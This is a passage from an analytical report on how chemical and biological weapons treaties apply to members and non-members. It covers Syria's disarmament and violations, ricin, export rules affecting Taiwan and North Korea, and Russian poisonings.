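The UN's findings also came too late to cause Syria's accession. By the end of August the United States was threatening air strikes based on its own intelligence. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria acceded on 14 September, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), two days before Sellström's team reported. TASS credits Russia's intervention with resolving the crisis, while The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy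 says* describes Russian and American pressure and a wish to avoid the air strikes. The two accounts are compatible, since Russia's offer was attractive mainly because of the threat. The UN team added independent proof that someone had used sarin, which no government on the Security Council could easily dismiss when the Council voted later that month.

### Resolution 2118 and the declared stockpile

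On 27 September 2013 the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council set Syria much shorter deadlines than the convention normally allows. Hours later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which made those deadlines binding under the UN Charter, so Syria could not have escaped them by withdrawing from the convention. According to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission, an advance team began work on 1 October. The convention did not take effect for Syria until two weeks later, so the first inspectors relied on the resolution and Syria's consent.

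Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had taken all of it out of the country by June 2014, and the American vessel Cape Ray destroyed the most dangerous part at sea. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all the chemicals that left Syria and of all 27 declared production facilities. Before 2013 no outside inspector could count or remove this stockpile, and the OPCW did the work during a civil war.

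Joining also made any Syrian gas attack from October 2013 onward plainly a violation, because the chemical convention's ban on use protects a member's own citizens. The legality of such attacks no longer depended on whether the Protocol applied to civil wars, which lawyers had disputed.

### Violations by a member

Syria's first declaration was incomplete. In 2014 it declared four more facilities (Horner 2014, *Syria Declares More Chemical Facilities*), and the OPCW formed a team to examine the gaps. That team and its successor raised 26 issues, some about large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that nobody had verified. UN experts also reported shipments that could have served a chemical weapons programme, sent to Syria from North Korea, which is outside the chemical ban.

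The government went on using gas. At first the OPCW could establish only that an attack had taken place. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW team to identify those responsible. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* lists the team's findings against the government, which include the use of chlorine at Sarmin in March 2015 and sarin at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Chlorine has many civilian uses, so the Sarmin attack did not prove that Syria had hidden a stockpile, but the sarin pointed to weapons or materials that Syria should have declared.

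Resolution 2118 said that the Council would impose measures if Syria violated it, but imposing them required another vote. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks. That autumn Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the joint team's mandate, which expired in November. *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says China voted "in lock step" with Russia, but China abstained in the autumn votes, where Russia's veto alone was enough to block the extension.

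The members of the chemical convention then moved the work to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let it identify attackers itself. Its new investigation team reported in April 2020 on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to:

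- declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had;
- resolve the remaining issues with its original declaration.

Syria did none of these things. On 21 April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the organisation. It remained a member, kept all its duties and could still attend meetings. No member had received such a penalty before.

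Overlapping institutions helped more here than they had at Ghouta. When Russia blocked one way of identifying attackers, the convention's members created another, which they could do because Syria had joined. But the OPCW team's reports cover attacks after Syria joined, so they leave out Ghouta, the worst attack. The penalty was also mild, and Bashar al-Assad's government ignored it for more than three and a half years, until rebels overthrew him.

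None of the harm after October 2013 came from a membership mismatch, because Syria had joined the chemical ban by then and was violating it. The earlier attack on Ghouta is harder to classify. If Syria had joined in the 1990s, Assad's government would probably have hidden some sarin, as it did later, but inspectors would have made it much harder to keep an arsenal of 1,300 tonnes and the army units to use it. The sarin attacks after 2013 killed far fewer people than the one on Ghouta, perhaps partly because the stockpile was smaller and partly because the government feared American air strikes. The lack of inspections therefore probably made an attack on Ghouta's scale easier, but was not the reason for it.

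### Ricin and the overlap between the conventions

In July 2014 Syria told the OPCW about a facility for producing ricin, a plant toxin, at Al-Maliha on the eastern edge of Damascus. Syria belonged to only one of the two conventions that ban toxin weapons, the chemical one. That convention's strictest list of controlled substances includes just two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, according to a 2023 OPCW report.

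The chemical convention was enough in this case. The OPCW treated the Al-Maliha plant as a chemical weapons production facility, so Syria had to destroy it under inspection. According to *Lost in the Gap* (Crowley and Dando, 2023), by July 2018 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every production facility Syria had declared, including this one. Ratifying the biological convention would have given Syria a second duty to get rid of any ricin weapons, but would not have brought in more inspectors to check that it did.

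AP's *OPCW document* reported in 2014 that Syria said it had disposed of "the entire quantity" of ricin before the chemical convention took effect for it. Syria therefore had no stock to declare, and the OPCW never verified how much there had been or what became of it. Syria also said that it had made the ricin for medical research. Crowley and Dando find this hard to reconcile with the declaration, because the convention's definition of a weapons production facility excludes a small plant that makes such substances for permitted purposes. They ask why, if the work was medical, Syria did not prove it and continue. The Hamburg researchers identified a government pharmaceutical factory as the likely site, which is consistent with either medical or weapons work. Bombing had largely destroyed the factory by the time they looked at satellite images.

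The late Julian Perry Robinson, a British scholar of chemical and biological weapons, warned that people who implement one treaty may leave toxins to the other, so that the area both cover becomes "a gulf into which things disappear". That did not happen to the Al-Maliha plant, perhaps because only one treaty applied in full and only one organisation could act. But the case supports his more general worry about neglect, because Jeremias and colleagues found that after November 2014 public documents did not mention the programme for more than a year. The OPCW has since tried to improve its ability to deal with toxins. In October 2026 Britain supported a proposal for a network of laboratories to analyse them, according to the *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* from its foreign ministry, the FCDO.

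If the plant had been growing bacteria or viruses for weapons, the chemical convention would not have applied, because a living organism is not a toxic chemical. Syria would not have had to declare the work to the OPCW. An inspector who happened to find the cultures could not have required Syria to list or destroy them, and other members could not have demanded a short-notice inspection. The table shows the position for each kind of weapon.

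| Activity in Syria | Before 14 October 2013 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Holding sarin | no treaty ban | banned, with OPCW inspection |
| Holding ricin as a weapon | a signatory's limited duty under the biological convention | also banned by the chemical convention, with OPCW inspection |
| Holding a living agent as a weapon | a signatory's limited duty | the same limited duty, with no inspection |
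| Using any of these | covered by custom and, between members, the Protocol; Secretary-General's Mechanism | the chemical convention also bans use of sarin and ricin; for a living agent, no change |

If Syria had ratified the biological convention, the third row would show a full ban but still no inspection. Other members could have called a meeting to discuss their suspicions or complained to the Security Council, where Russia would probably have protected Assad. So the lack of inspectors is a bigger problem here than Syria's absence from the treaty. It is also uncertain whether there was anything to find. NTI's *Syria Biological Overview* says that a biotechnology industry is not enough to confirm an offensive weapons programme, and that most public discussion has been speculative. Makdissi's remark and the ricin plant give reason for suspicion but do not prove that Syria had living agents.

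### Inspections since Assad's fall

Rebels drove Assad from power in December 2024. Syria remained a party to the convention, so its new rulers inherited all its duties and a long list of unanswered questions. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, visited Damascus in February 2025, and his teams began inspecting sites in March.

Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have had some connection with chemical weapons. By late May 2026 its inspectors had visited more than 20 places and taken 19 samples, some from buried, decaying barrels that contained two chemical warfare agents. The Syrian authorities handed over 37 boxes of documents. However, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. In March 2026 the inspectors left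 for several weeks because of fighting in the region.

In December 2024 Israel said that it had bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria so that they would not fall into the wrong hands. Israel is not a member of the convention and so had no right to request an OPCW inspection there, though air strikes were also much faster than any inspection. Arias warned that such strikes could spread contamination and destroy evidence. The OPCW (2025) recorded that events since Assad's fall had "disrupted OPCW-related activities", but did not attribute this to any single cause.

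In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites on the coast and in central Syria. The government added new weapons, materials and sites to Syria's declaration on 15 June. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other members sponsored. That day it also approved plans for verifying destruction and storage at two sites.

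Syria had not met the conditions that the members had set in 2021. Nineteen of the 26 issues were still open ten days before the decision, according to Abdulghany. But the previous November, the members had allowed the Council to restore Syria's rights on the basis of progress alone. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) says that this creates no precedent, but another suspended member could still ask for the same treatment. The members had a good reason to be flexible, though, because the suspension was meant to put pressure on a government that refused to cooperate, and that government was no longer in power.

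In August 2026 Syria destroyed 42 of the aerial bombs found in May. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that this was the first destruction of declared Syrian chemical weapons that the OPCW had verified since 2014. Early that November an OPCW team found more suspected production equipment. The Syrian minister Raed al-Saleh told the convention's members that a first chemical missile had been destroyed, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). He may have been referring to one of the 42 bombs. Russia, where Assad now lives, welcomed the progress but still disputes the findings about his government's attacks. At a Security Council meeting in September, its ambassador accused the OPCW of politicising the investigation, according to *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials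 in break with Assad era* (The National, 2026).

At the pace of the first fourteen months, visiting the other suspected sites would take until about 2031. The OPCW and the Syrian government have agreed to speed up the visits, but the OPCW expects to need an extra 12.3 million euros for Syria in 2027, and late payments from members have forced it to plan a pause in its operations.

The new government has not made a similar start on biological weapons. UNODA's 2026 list still has Syria only as a signatory of the biological convention, and Syria shows no public sign of ratifying it. The government may have more urgent things to do as it rebuilds the country after a civil war. Hostility to treaties is an unlikely reason, since Syria joined an international partnership against impunity for chemical attacks in October 2026, according to *Syria welcomes joining International Partnership against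 Chemical Weapons Impunity* (Alsaidi, 2026). Syria says it has now given the OPCW more than 100,000 official documents, but if any of them describe work on living agents, the OPCW has no mandate to follow it up.

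## North Korea and the trade rules against non-members

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under the threat of air strikes. The convention puts milder pressure on other non-members by limiting what its members may sell them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such rule. Its members may not help anyone make biological weapons, but in ordinary trade they may treat members and non-members alike.

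The limits are based on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Which schedule a chemical is on depends on how dangerous it is and how much ordinary industry needs it. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, by two OPCW officials, Rautenbach and Kumar, explains the rules for each schedule.

| List | What it contains | Sales between members | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | weapons agents such as sarin and their closest ingredients, with little or no peaceful use | small amounts for research, medicine or protection, with 30 days' notice to the OPCW | banned since 1997 |
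| Schedule 2 | riskier industrial chemicals, used for example in textile dyeing and flame retardants | allowed, with yearly reports | banned since 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | chemicals that industry uses in bulk, for example in plastics, cosmetics and cement | allowed, with yearly reports | allowed with an end-use certificate |

The Schedule 1 ban does little harm to a non-member with peaceful aims, because hardly anyone trades in these chemicals. The Schedule 2 ban does more harm. Members may neither sell these chemicals to non-members nor buy from them, so a company in a non-member state loses customers as well as suppliers. The Schedule 2 ban began three years after the convention took effect, which gave governments time to join. In May 2000 the members exempted some dilute products and consumer goods packed for retail sale.

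For sales of Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member, the seller's government must get a certificate from the buyer's government. Under the treaty text in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the buyer's government must state the quantity, the purpose and the names of the end users, and promise that nobody will use the chemicals for weapons or pass them on to another country. A government that wanted the chemicals for weapons could still sign the certificate. The treaty also required members to consider further measures after five years, but Rautenbach and Kumar, writing in about 2023, still describe these sales as legal.

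Enforcement depends on each member's own laws and customs officers. In August 2025 the OPCW counted only 133 members whose laws fully covered the reporting of Schedule 2 transfers. In the other 60, a forbidden sale might leave no official record. Rautenbach and Kumar note that the amounts members report exporting and importing often do not match, partly because of clerical errors and shipments that leave in one year and arrive in the next. These innocent mismatches make a real diversion harder to notice.

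Each state that joins increases the pressure on non-members, because non-members lose another supplier. Some proposed AI treaties would withhold advanced chips from non-members on the same principle.

### Whether the rules brought states in

Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade measures with promoting membership, but they give no evidence. The dates when states joined provide a rough test of this claim. The table counts each state from the day it deposited its papers.

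| Date | Members | Joined since the row above | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 1997 | 87 | – | the convention takes effect |
| End of 1999 | 129 | 42 | |
| 28 April 2000 | 135 | 6 | last day before the Schedule 2 ban |
| End of 2002 | 148 | 13 | |
| End of 2006 | 181 | 33 | OPCW recruitment plan (2003); Libya joins (2004) |
| End of 2009 | 188 | 7 | Iraq joins |
| End of 2018 | 193 | 5 | Syria joins (2013) |
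| 2026 | 193 | 0 | |

If governments were joining to protect their trade, more should have joined just before April 2000 and fewer afterwards. This happened to some extent. Six states, including Malaysia, Colombia and Kazakhstan, joined between mid-February and 20 April 2000, and then none joined until August. But accessions also clustered when no deadline was near. No state joined between mid-November 1998 and mid-May 1999, and then four joined within two weeks. The slowdown after 2000 may also have occurred only because the keenest governments had already joined.

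The United States provides better evidence. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to approve the convention, which is unusual for an industry whose own factories would be inspected. Their trade association warned that staying out could cost them up to 600 million dollars a year in exports. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect, though senators had security reasons as well.

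Trade restrictions explain the growth in membership after 2002 less well, because 33 states joined in four years without any new restriction. In October 2003 the OPCW adopted a plan to recruit the remaining states through diplomatic visits and help with drafting laws. Many of the states that joined were small or poor, such as Tuvalu and Rwanda, and had little chemical industry to protect. In his foreword to *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, edited by Thakur and Haru (2006), Rogelio Pfirter, who then led the OPCW, credited the growth to the security and development benefits of membership, which include help against chemical attack and support for peaceful chemistry. Pfirter had an interest in praising his organisation's programmes, as Rautenbach and Kumar had in praising its rules.

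The states with weapons programmes did not respond to trade pressure. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention after almost four years under the Schedule 2 ban because of a disarmament deal, Iraq after almost nine because of an invasion, and Syria after thirteen because of the threat of air strikes. Egypt, Israel and North Korea remain outside the convention after more than 26 years under the ban.

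The biological convention has no trade penalty for non-members, and it gained members more slowly. By the end of 2009, 34 years after it took effect, it had about 163 members, while the chemical convention had 188 after less than 13 years. The trade rules may explain part of the difference, but the chemical convention also had the OPCW, with its staff, budget and training courses, to attract members. The trade rules probably mattered most to governments with a chemical industry to protect and no weapons they wanted to keep.

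### The cost to Taiwan

Taiwan has a chemical industry but cannot join the convention, because China regards the island as part of its territory and Taiwan has not had a seat at the UN since 1971. In 2002 its government said it fully complied with the convention anyway.

When the Schedule 2 ban began, the Taiwanese lawyers Chou and Liu wrote in *Controls on Trade in Chemicals* that they expected it to disrupt supplies to makers of plastics, medicines, cosmetics, textiles, dyes and farm chemicals. Taiwan's market was too small to make local production worthwhile, so some companies might have to move abroad. Their *Taiwan Considers Action to Lessen Impact on Industry of Chemical Weapons Convention* listed the options the government was considering. Companies could switch to weaker mixtures or substitutes, or buy from other non-members. The government could also seek treatment as if Taiwan were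 a member, or allow indirect imports from mainland China.

Taiwan dealt with the ban mainly by importing from China. The American Institute in Taiwan, which serves as an unofficial US embassy, described the trade in a secret cable in March 2007, *CWC-Restricted Chemicals in Taiwan*, which later leaked. Taiwanese customs records showed imports of about $5 million worth of Schedule 2 chemicals from China between January 2004 and October 2006, and no other acknowledged foreign supplier. China said the ban did not apply because these were "internal transfers", not exports. It also supplied about half of Taiwan's Schedule 3 imports. Chinese exporters needed only a certificate from a private industry association in Taiwan, while exporters in other member states needed one from the Taiwanese government.

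With these imports, old stocks and a little local production, Taiwan had no acute shortage. The diplomats worried more about its dependence on China. Taiwan then did about two-thirds of the world's contract manufacturing of computer chips, and its high-tech factories needed small amounts of the restricted chemicals. China could have disrupted that industry by stopping shipments worth less than 2 million dollars a year. The trade rules had given a commercial advantage to China, which was keeping Taiwan out of the convention.

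Taiwan also had no way to prove that it was not developing chemical weapons. Japan refused to support Taiwan's participation in the convention in 2006 because it suspected Taiwan of developing them, according to another leaked cable, the American Institute in Taiwan's *MTAG* (2006). OPCW inspectors had no right to visit and investigate unless Taiwan took part. A Taiwanese military research director had denied that Taiwan needed such weapons, according to FAS's *Taiwan*, and the American diplomats saw no sign of a programme in 2007, but they had no inspections to rely on either.

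The diplomats suggested that Australia, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States inspect Taiwan's chemical sites themselves and replace China as its supplier. Taiwanese officials reacted well but said the idea needed approval at the highest level. There is no public sign that such inspections began. China said it was open to practical solutions, but its proposals required Taiwan to accept first that there is only one China. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) has a heading on how the convention applies in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, but the text below it describes arrangements only for Hong Kong and Macao.

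Exclusion also made it harder for Taiwan to control its own exporters. Officials told Hanham, Dill and colleagues (*Taiwan's Export Control System*, 2017) that companies were less willing to follow international rules that Taiwan had no part in making. Many smaller firms thought China would sell whatever they turned down. Hanham and colleagues still judged Taiwan's export control system strong overall, and found 25 prosecuted cases involving Taiwanese people or companies. A Japanese company used a Taiwanese trader to send North Korea freeze-drying equipment with possible uses in biological warfare (Kassenova, *A 'Black Hole' in the Global Nonproliferation Regime*, 2011). In another case, a Taiwanese company made 14 shipments for North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes in 2006 and 2007, and those responsible received only suspended sentences.

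### North Korea and the killing of Kim Jong Nam

South Korea's defence ministry has long estimated that North Korea has 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Because North Korea has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, no inspector has been able to check this estimate.

The trade rules were unlikely to persuade North Korea to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has its own chemical industry and buys foreign goods through middlemen. Since 2016 the Security Council has also banned most of its previously legal exports because of its nuclear weapons. A government that accepts those losses is unlikely to disarm for better access to industrial chemicals.

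North Korea joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, in 1987, but it has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have them. This looks like a choice of the less demanding treaty, although the chemical convention did not yet exist in 1987. The American government accuses North Korea of keeping a biological weapons programme in violation of the biological convention, which North Korea denies.

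On 13 February 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur airport smeared a liquid on the face of Kim Jong Nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader. He died soon afterwards. Malaysian government chemists identified the liquid as VX, a nerve agent on Schedule 1. Police suspected four North Korean men of organising the attack, but they had flown out the same day. The women said they had thought they were taking part in a television prank. Prosecutors dropped the murder charges in 2019, and both women went home. North Korea denied any role and disputed that VX had killed him.

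If North Korea's government ordered the killing, it probably broke none of the three treaties on chemical and biological weapons. The Protocol covers use in war, the biological convention does not cover VX, and North Korea had not joined the chemical convention. It is unclear whether the customary ban on using these weapons in armed conflict extends to a murder in peacetime. The killers still broke Malaysian law, and North Korea would have breached Security Council Resolution 1718 of 2006 just by having VX, because the resolution required it to abandon all its programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

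Malaysia had been a member of the chemical convention since 2000, so the OPCW could offer it experts and technical help. In March 2017 the OPCW's Executive Council expressed grave concern. But North Korea was not a member, so the OPCW could not require it to declare its VX or admit inspectors, and it had no membership rights that the OPCW could suspend. Any UN member could have asked for an investigation under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, but no government is known to have done so. In 2018 the United States concluded that North Korea's government was responsible and imposed its own sanctions.

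If North Korea had been a member, the killing would have been a clear violation, and other members could have demanded a short-notice inspection. But membership might not have prevented it. The attack required very little VX, and a government willing to use it for a secret murder would presumably have hidden some from inspectors, as Assad's government hid chemical weapons.

### North Korean shipments to Syria

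The convention's trade rules cover listed chemicals but not the equipment a weapons programme also needs, so they are a poor defence against what North Korea sells. In 2018 a UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea reported more than 40 previously unknown shipments from the country to Syria between 2012 and 2017. Some contained missile parts, and others contained tiles, valves and thermometers that could have been used in a chemical weapons plant. Around the beginning of 2017, two governments stopped cargoes of the tiles on their way to a company linked to the Syrian agency responsible for chemical weapons. Syria told the panel that the only North Koreans in the country were involved in sport. The panel did not show that any of the goods had ended up in a weapons plant.

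If the goods were for chemical weapons, Syria violated the Chemical Weapons Convention by buying them after it joined in October 2013. North Korea was not a member, but Resolution 1718 had banned it from exporting arms and many goods related to weapons of mass destruction. That ban did not stop the trade, so it is doubtful that a promise under the convention would have. OPCW inspectors might have deterred some sales, but only if North Korea had let them see the relevant factories.

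The Security Council can impose measures on a state whether or not it has joined a treaty, but any permanent member can veto them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel stopped work at the end of April.

### Export controls without a treaty

The Australia Group, which grew out of Western efforts to cut off Iraq's suppliers in the 1980s, now has 42 countries and the European Union as members. It has no treaty and no inspectors. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment, require their companies to get a licence before exporting them, and tell one another when they refuse one. The lists are broader than the chemical convention's schedules and apply whether or not the buyer's government has joined a convention.

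For that reason, some governments consider the group unfair. According to NTI, they complain that it restricts sales to members in good standing of the chemical convention. Under that convention, members must not hinder peaceful chemical trade among themselves, and the biological convention gives its members a similar right. A preprint, *BWC Article X* (2025), traces the dispute through the failed negotiations on a protocol to strengthen the biological convention. Some members wanted to abolish all restrictions between members, and others wanted a body that could rule on refused sales. Developing countries complained that the controls fell mostly on them.

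Exporting governments reply that they require licenses for these goods but rarely refuse them. In the 2000 fiscal year, American companies made 729 applications for controlled exports, worth $542 million, and the U.S. Department of Commerce insisted that the United States turned down very few. These figures leave out customers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

The complaint is more persuasive for chemicals than for biology. Members of the chemical convention accept inspections, which gives exporters some reason to trust them, while membership of the biological convention gives exporters much less. Even for members of the chemical convention, Syria's record shows why exporters want to judge each buyer for themselves.

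But these separate judgements weaken the reward for joining. In 1992 the Australia Group promised to review its controls, aiming to remove them for states that joined the chemical convention and fully complied with it. The controls still exist, so a government such as Iran's can say that it accepted inspections and did not get free trade in return. Exporters also make exceptions for non-members they trust. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *2000 Foreign Policy Report*, the United States required licences to export production technology for four chemicals to any non-member except Israel and Taiwan.

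The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 to extend export controls to every country, after investigators exposed a private network selling nuclear weapons technology. The resolution requires governments to control exports and goods in transit that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to punish companies that break the rules. It can help against the middlemen North Korea uses in other countries, even where the government has not joined the relevant treaty. But the committee that oversees the resolution cannot inspect a country or punish it for doing nothing.

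Kassenova points out that the resolution does not formally bind Taiwan, because Taiwan is not in the UN. Taiwan adopted the Australia Group's lists in 1998 anyway, and in 2004 it also began to control unlisted goods that a buyer might use for such weapons. North Korea has been a UN member since 1991, so the resolution binds it, but it has never sent the committee a report on its compliance.

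## Russian violations of treaties Russia had joined

Unlike North Korea, Russia belongs to all three treaties. The Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol in 1928 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. Russia inherited both memberships and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. If Russia has broken these treaties, a difference in membership can't be the reason.

### The Soviet biological programme

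The Soviet Union was one of the biological convention's three depositaries, along with Britain and the United States. In 1974, after signing the convention but before ratifying it, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, which officially developed medicines and vaccines but also worked secretly on biological weapons, alongside the defence ministry's own laboratories. The whole programme was the largest of its kind that historians know of, and by the 1980s it employed tens of thousands of people, up to 60,000 by some estimates.

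Some former participants in the Soviet program have said they believed the United States had only pretended to give up its own biological weapons, though this claim also helps excuse their work on illegal weapons. The convention gave the Soviet government no way to check, so the lack of inspections may have encouraged the violation as well as hidden it.

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, and got the same answer, but it had no right to send inspectors. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who challenged the yellow rain allegation, at first found the Soviet account plausible.

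Meselson could investigate in the city only in 1992 and 1993. His team worked out where the victims had been during the day on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory, in line with that day's wind, and farm animals had died in villages further along the same line. This pattern would result from an accidental release from the laboratory but not from contaminated meat.

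By then other members knew about the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments raised his account privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and did not complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. Both governments also wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on Germany and nuclear arms.

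President Boris Yeltsin banned the work by decree in April 1992, and in May he told a newspaper that a military project had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia also acknowledged a past offensive programme in its annual report under the convention that year. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, starting with civilian ones. The visits took place in 1993 and 1994 and included commercial drug plants in the West. But the three governments could not agree on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the talks ended in the mid-1990s without a visit to any Russian military laboratory. Since 2021 the American government has said that Russia has an offensive biological programme, which Russia denies.

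The three governments were trying to agree on the inspections that the biological convention lacked, but Russia could stop the process at any stage by withholding consent. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, a state consents to routine inspections once, when it joins.

### The nerve-agent poisonings

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile in the world. In September 2017, the OPCW verified that Russia had destroyed the last of it. On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent.

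This was the first of four cases in which Western governments have accused Russia of using chemical weapons. The OPCW identified the substance in three of them and has not named the attacker in any.

| Case | What the OPCW found | What governments concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Salisbury, 2018 | the nerve agent that Britain had identified | Britain and its allies blamed Russia |
| Poisoning of Alexei Navalny, 2020 | a nerve agent of the Novichok type | Germany and its allies blamed Russia |
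| Navalny's death, 2024 | no laboratory finding of its own | five governments reported the toxin epibatidine and blamed Russia |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | the tear gas CS in several samples | Ukraine and its allies blame Russian forces and also allege the use of chloropicrin, a choking agent |

Soviet chemists developed a family of nerve agents called Novichoks. None of them was on the chemical convention's schedules when Russia joined. Members added several in late 2019, but the OPCW found a closely related, unlisted agent in Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition politician. The convention still banned this agent, because the ban covers any toxic chemical used to harm people, listed or not. But the schedules determine what members must routinely declare, so a government can avoid that duty by developing an unlisted variant.

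Russia denied involvement in both poisonings. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the Salisbury attack. The Czech Republic (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that members were still waiting for a credible Russian explanation of the 2020 poisoning.

Any member could have asked for a short-notice inspection in Russia, but none is known to have done so. One reason may be that the poisoner needed very little of the agent. Inspections are much better at finding stockpiles than such small amounts, so inspectors would have had to know which laboratory to search. If they had found nothing, Russia could have presented the result as proof of its innocence.

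### Epibatidine and the choice of treaty

Navalny died in an Arctic prison on 16 February 2024. About two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their national laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from his body. In the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), the five countries called poisoning the highly likely cause of death and accused Russia of breaching both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that the samples were smuggled abroad and that the United States did not dispute the finding. Russia says Navalny died of natural causes and has called the announcement disinformation.

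Epibatidine comes from a South American frog and does not occur naturally in Russia. That alone does not point to a Russian state laboratory, because chemists in several countries have studied the substance as a possible painkiller since the 1990s. The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения* notes that a Russian state institute, which earlier investigations had linked to Novichok, published a paper on epibatidine in 2013. The stronger argument is that Navalny was a prisoner and the Russian state controlled who could reach him.

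Russia also raised a legal objection. Its representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that toxins fall under the biological convention, so the OPCW could not discuss epibatidine. Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* describes the note that Russia circulated to the members. Julian Perry Robinson had feared that toxins would fall into a gap between the two treaties, and Russia was arguing for that outcome. Russia belongs to both conventions, so it was not claiming to be free to use toxins, but it was asking members to take the complaint to the biological convention, which has no inspectors.

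The OPCW's head at the time, Fernando Arias, rejected the argument. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), he said that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. He added that the biological convention could also deal with the case, but that the chemical convention still applied. The OPCW's handling of Syria's ricin plant supports his position.

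For a state that has joined both conventions, then, the overlap means that one killing can break two promises. The practical difference lies in what other members can do about it:

- **Under the biological convention**, they can hold a consultative meeting or complain to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The only member ever to make such a complaint is Russia itself, which in October 2022 accused the United States and Ukraine of running illegal laboratories. The Council rejected its proposal for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour.
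- **Under the chemical convention**, they can ask Russia for a formal clarification, request an inspection or vote on penalties, and no state has a veto. Several governments chose the mildest of these steps and asked for clarification.

Governments also acted outside both treaties. On 3 July 2026, the EU sanctioned six Russians involved in developing chemical weapons, including epibatidine, according to UNN's *The EU has extended the sanctions mechanism concerning the use of chemical* (2026). Nine other European countries aligned themselves with the decision, according to The Brussels Times' *Non-EU countries pledge compliance with EU sanctions on chemical weapons* (2026). Britain sanctioned two Russian researchers over the toxin, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*. Russia could not veto these measures, but a travel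 ban and an asset freeze have little effect on a scientist who has no property in Europe and no plans to travel there.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia disputes the facts because it cannot argue, as American officials did over Vietnam, that the ban leaves out tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention settled that point, and both Russia and Ukraine are members.

In May 2024 the OPCW said that neither side had substantiated its accusations against the other. That November it confirmed the presence of the riot control agent CS for the first time, after two laboratories found it in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield* explains that such attacks are meant to drive soldiers out of cover so that drones or artillery can kill them. The headline of Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used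 riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* went further than the OPCW, which had identified the substance but not who used it.

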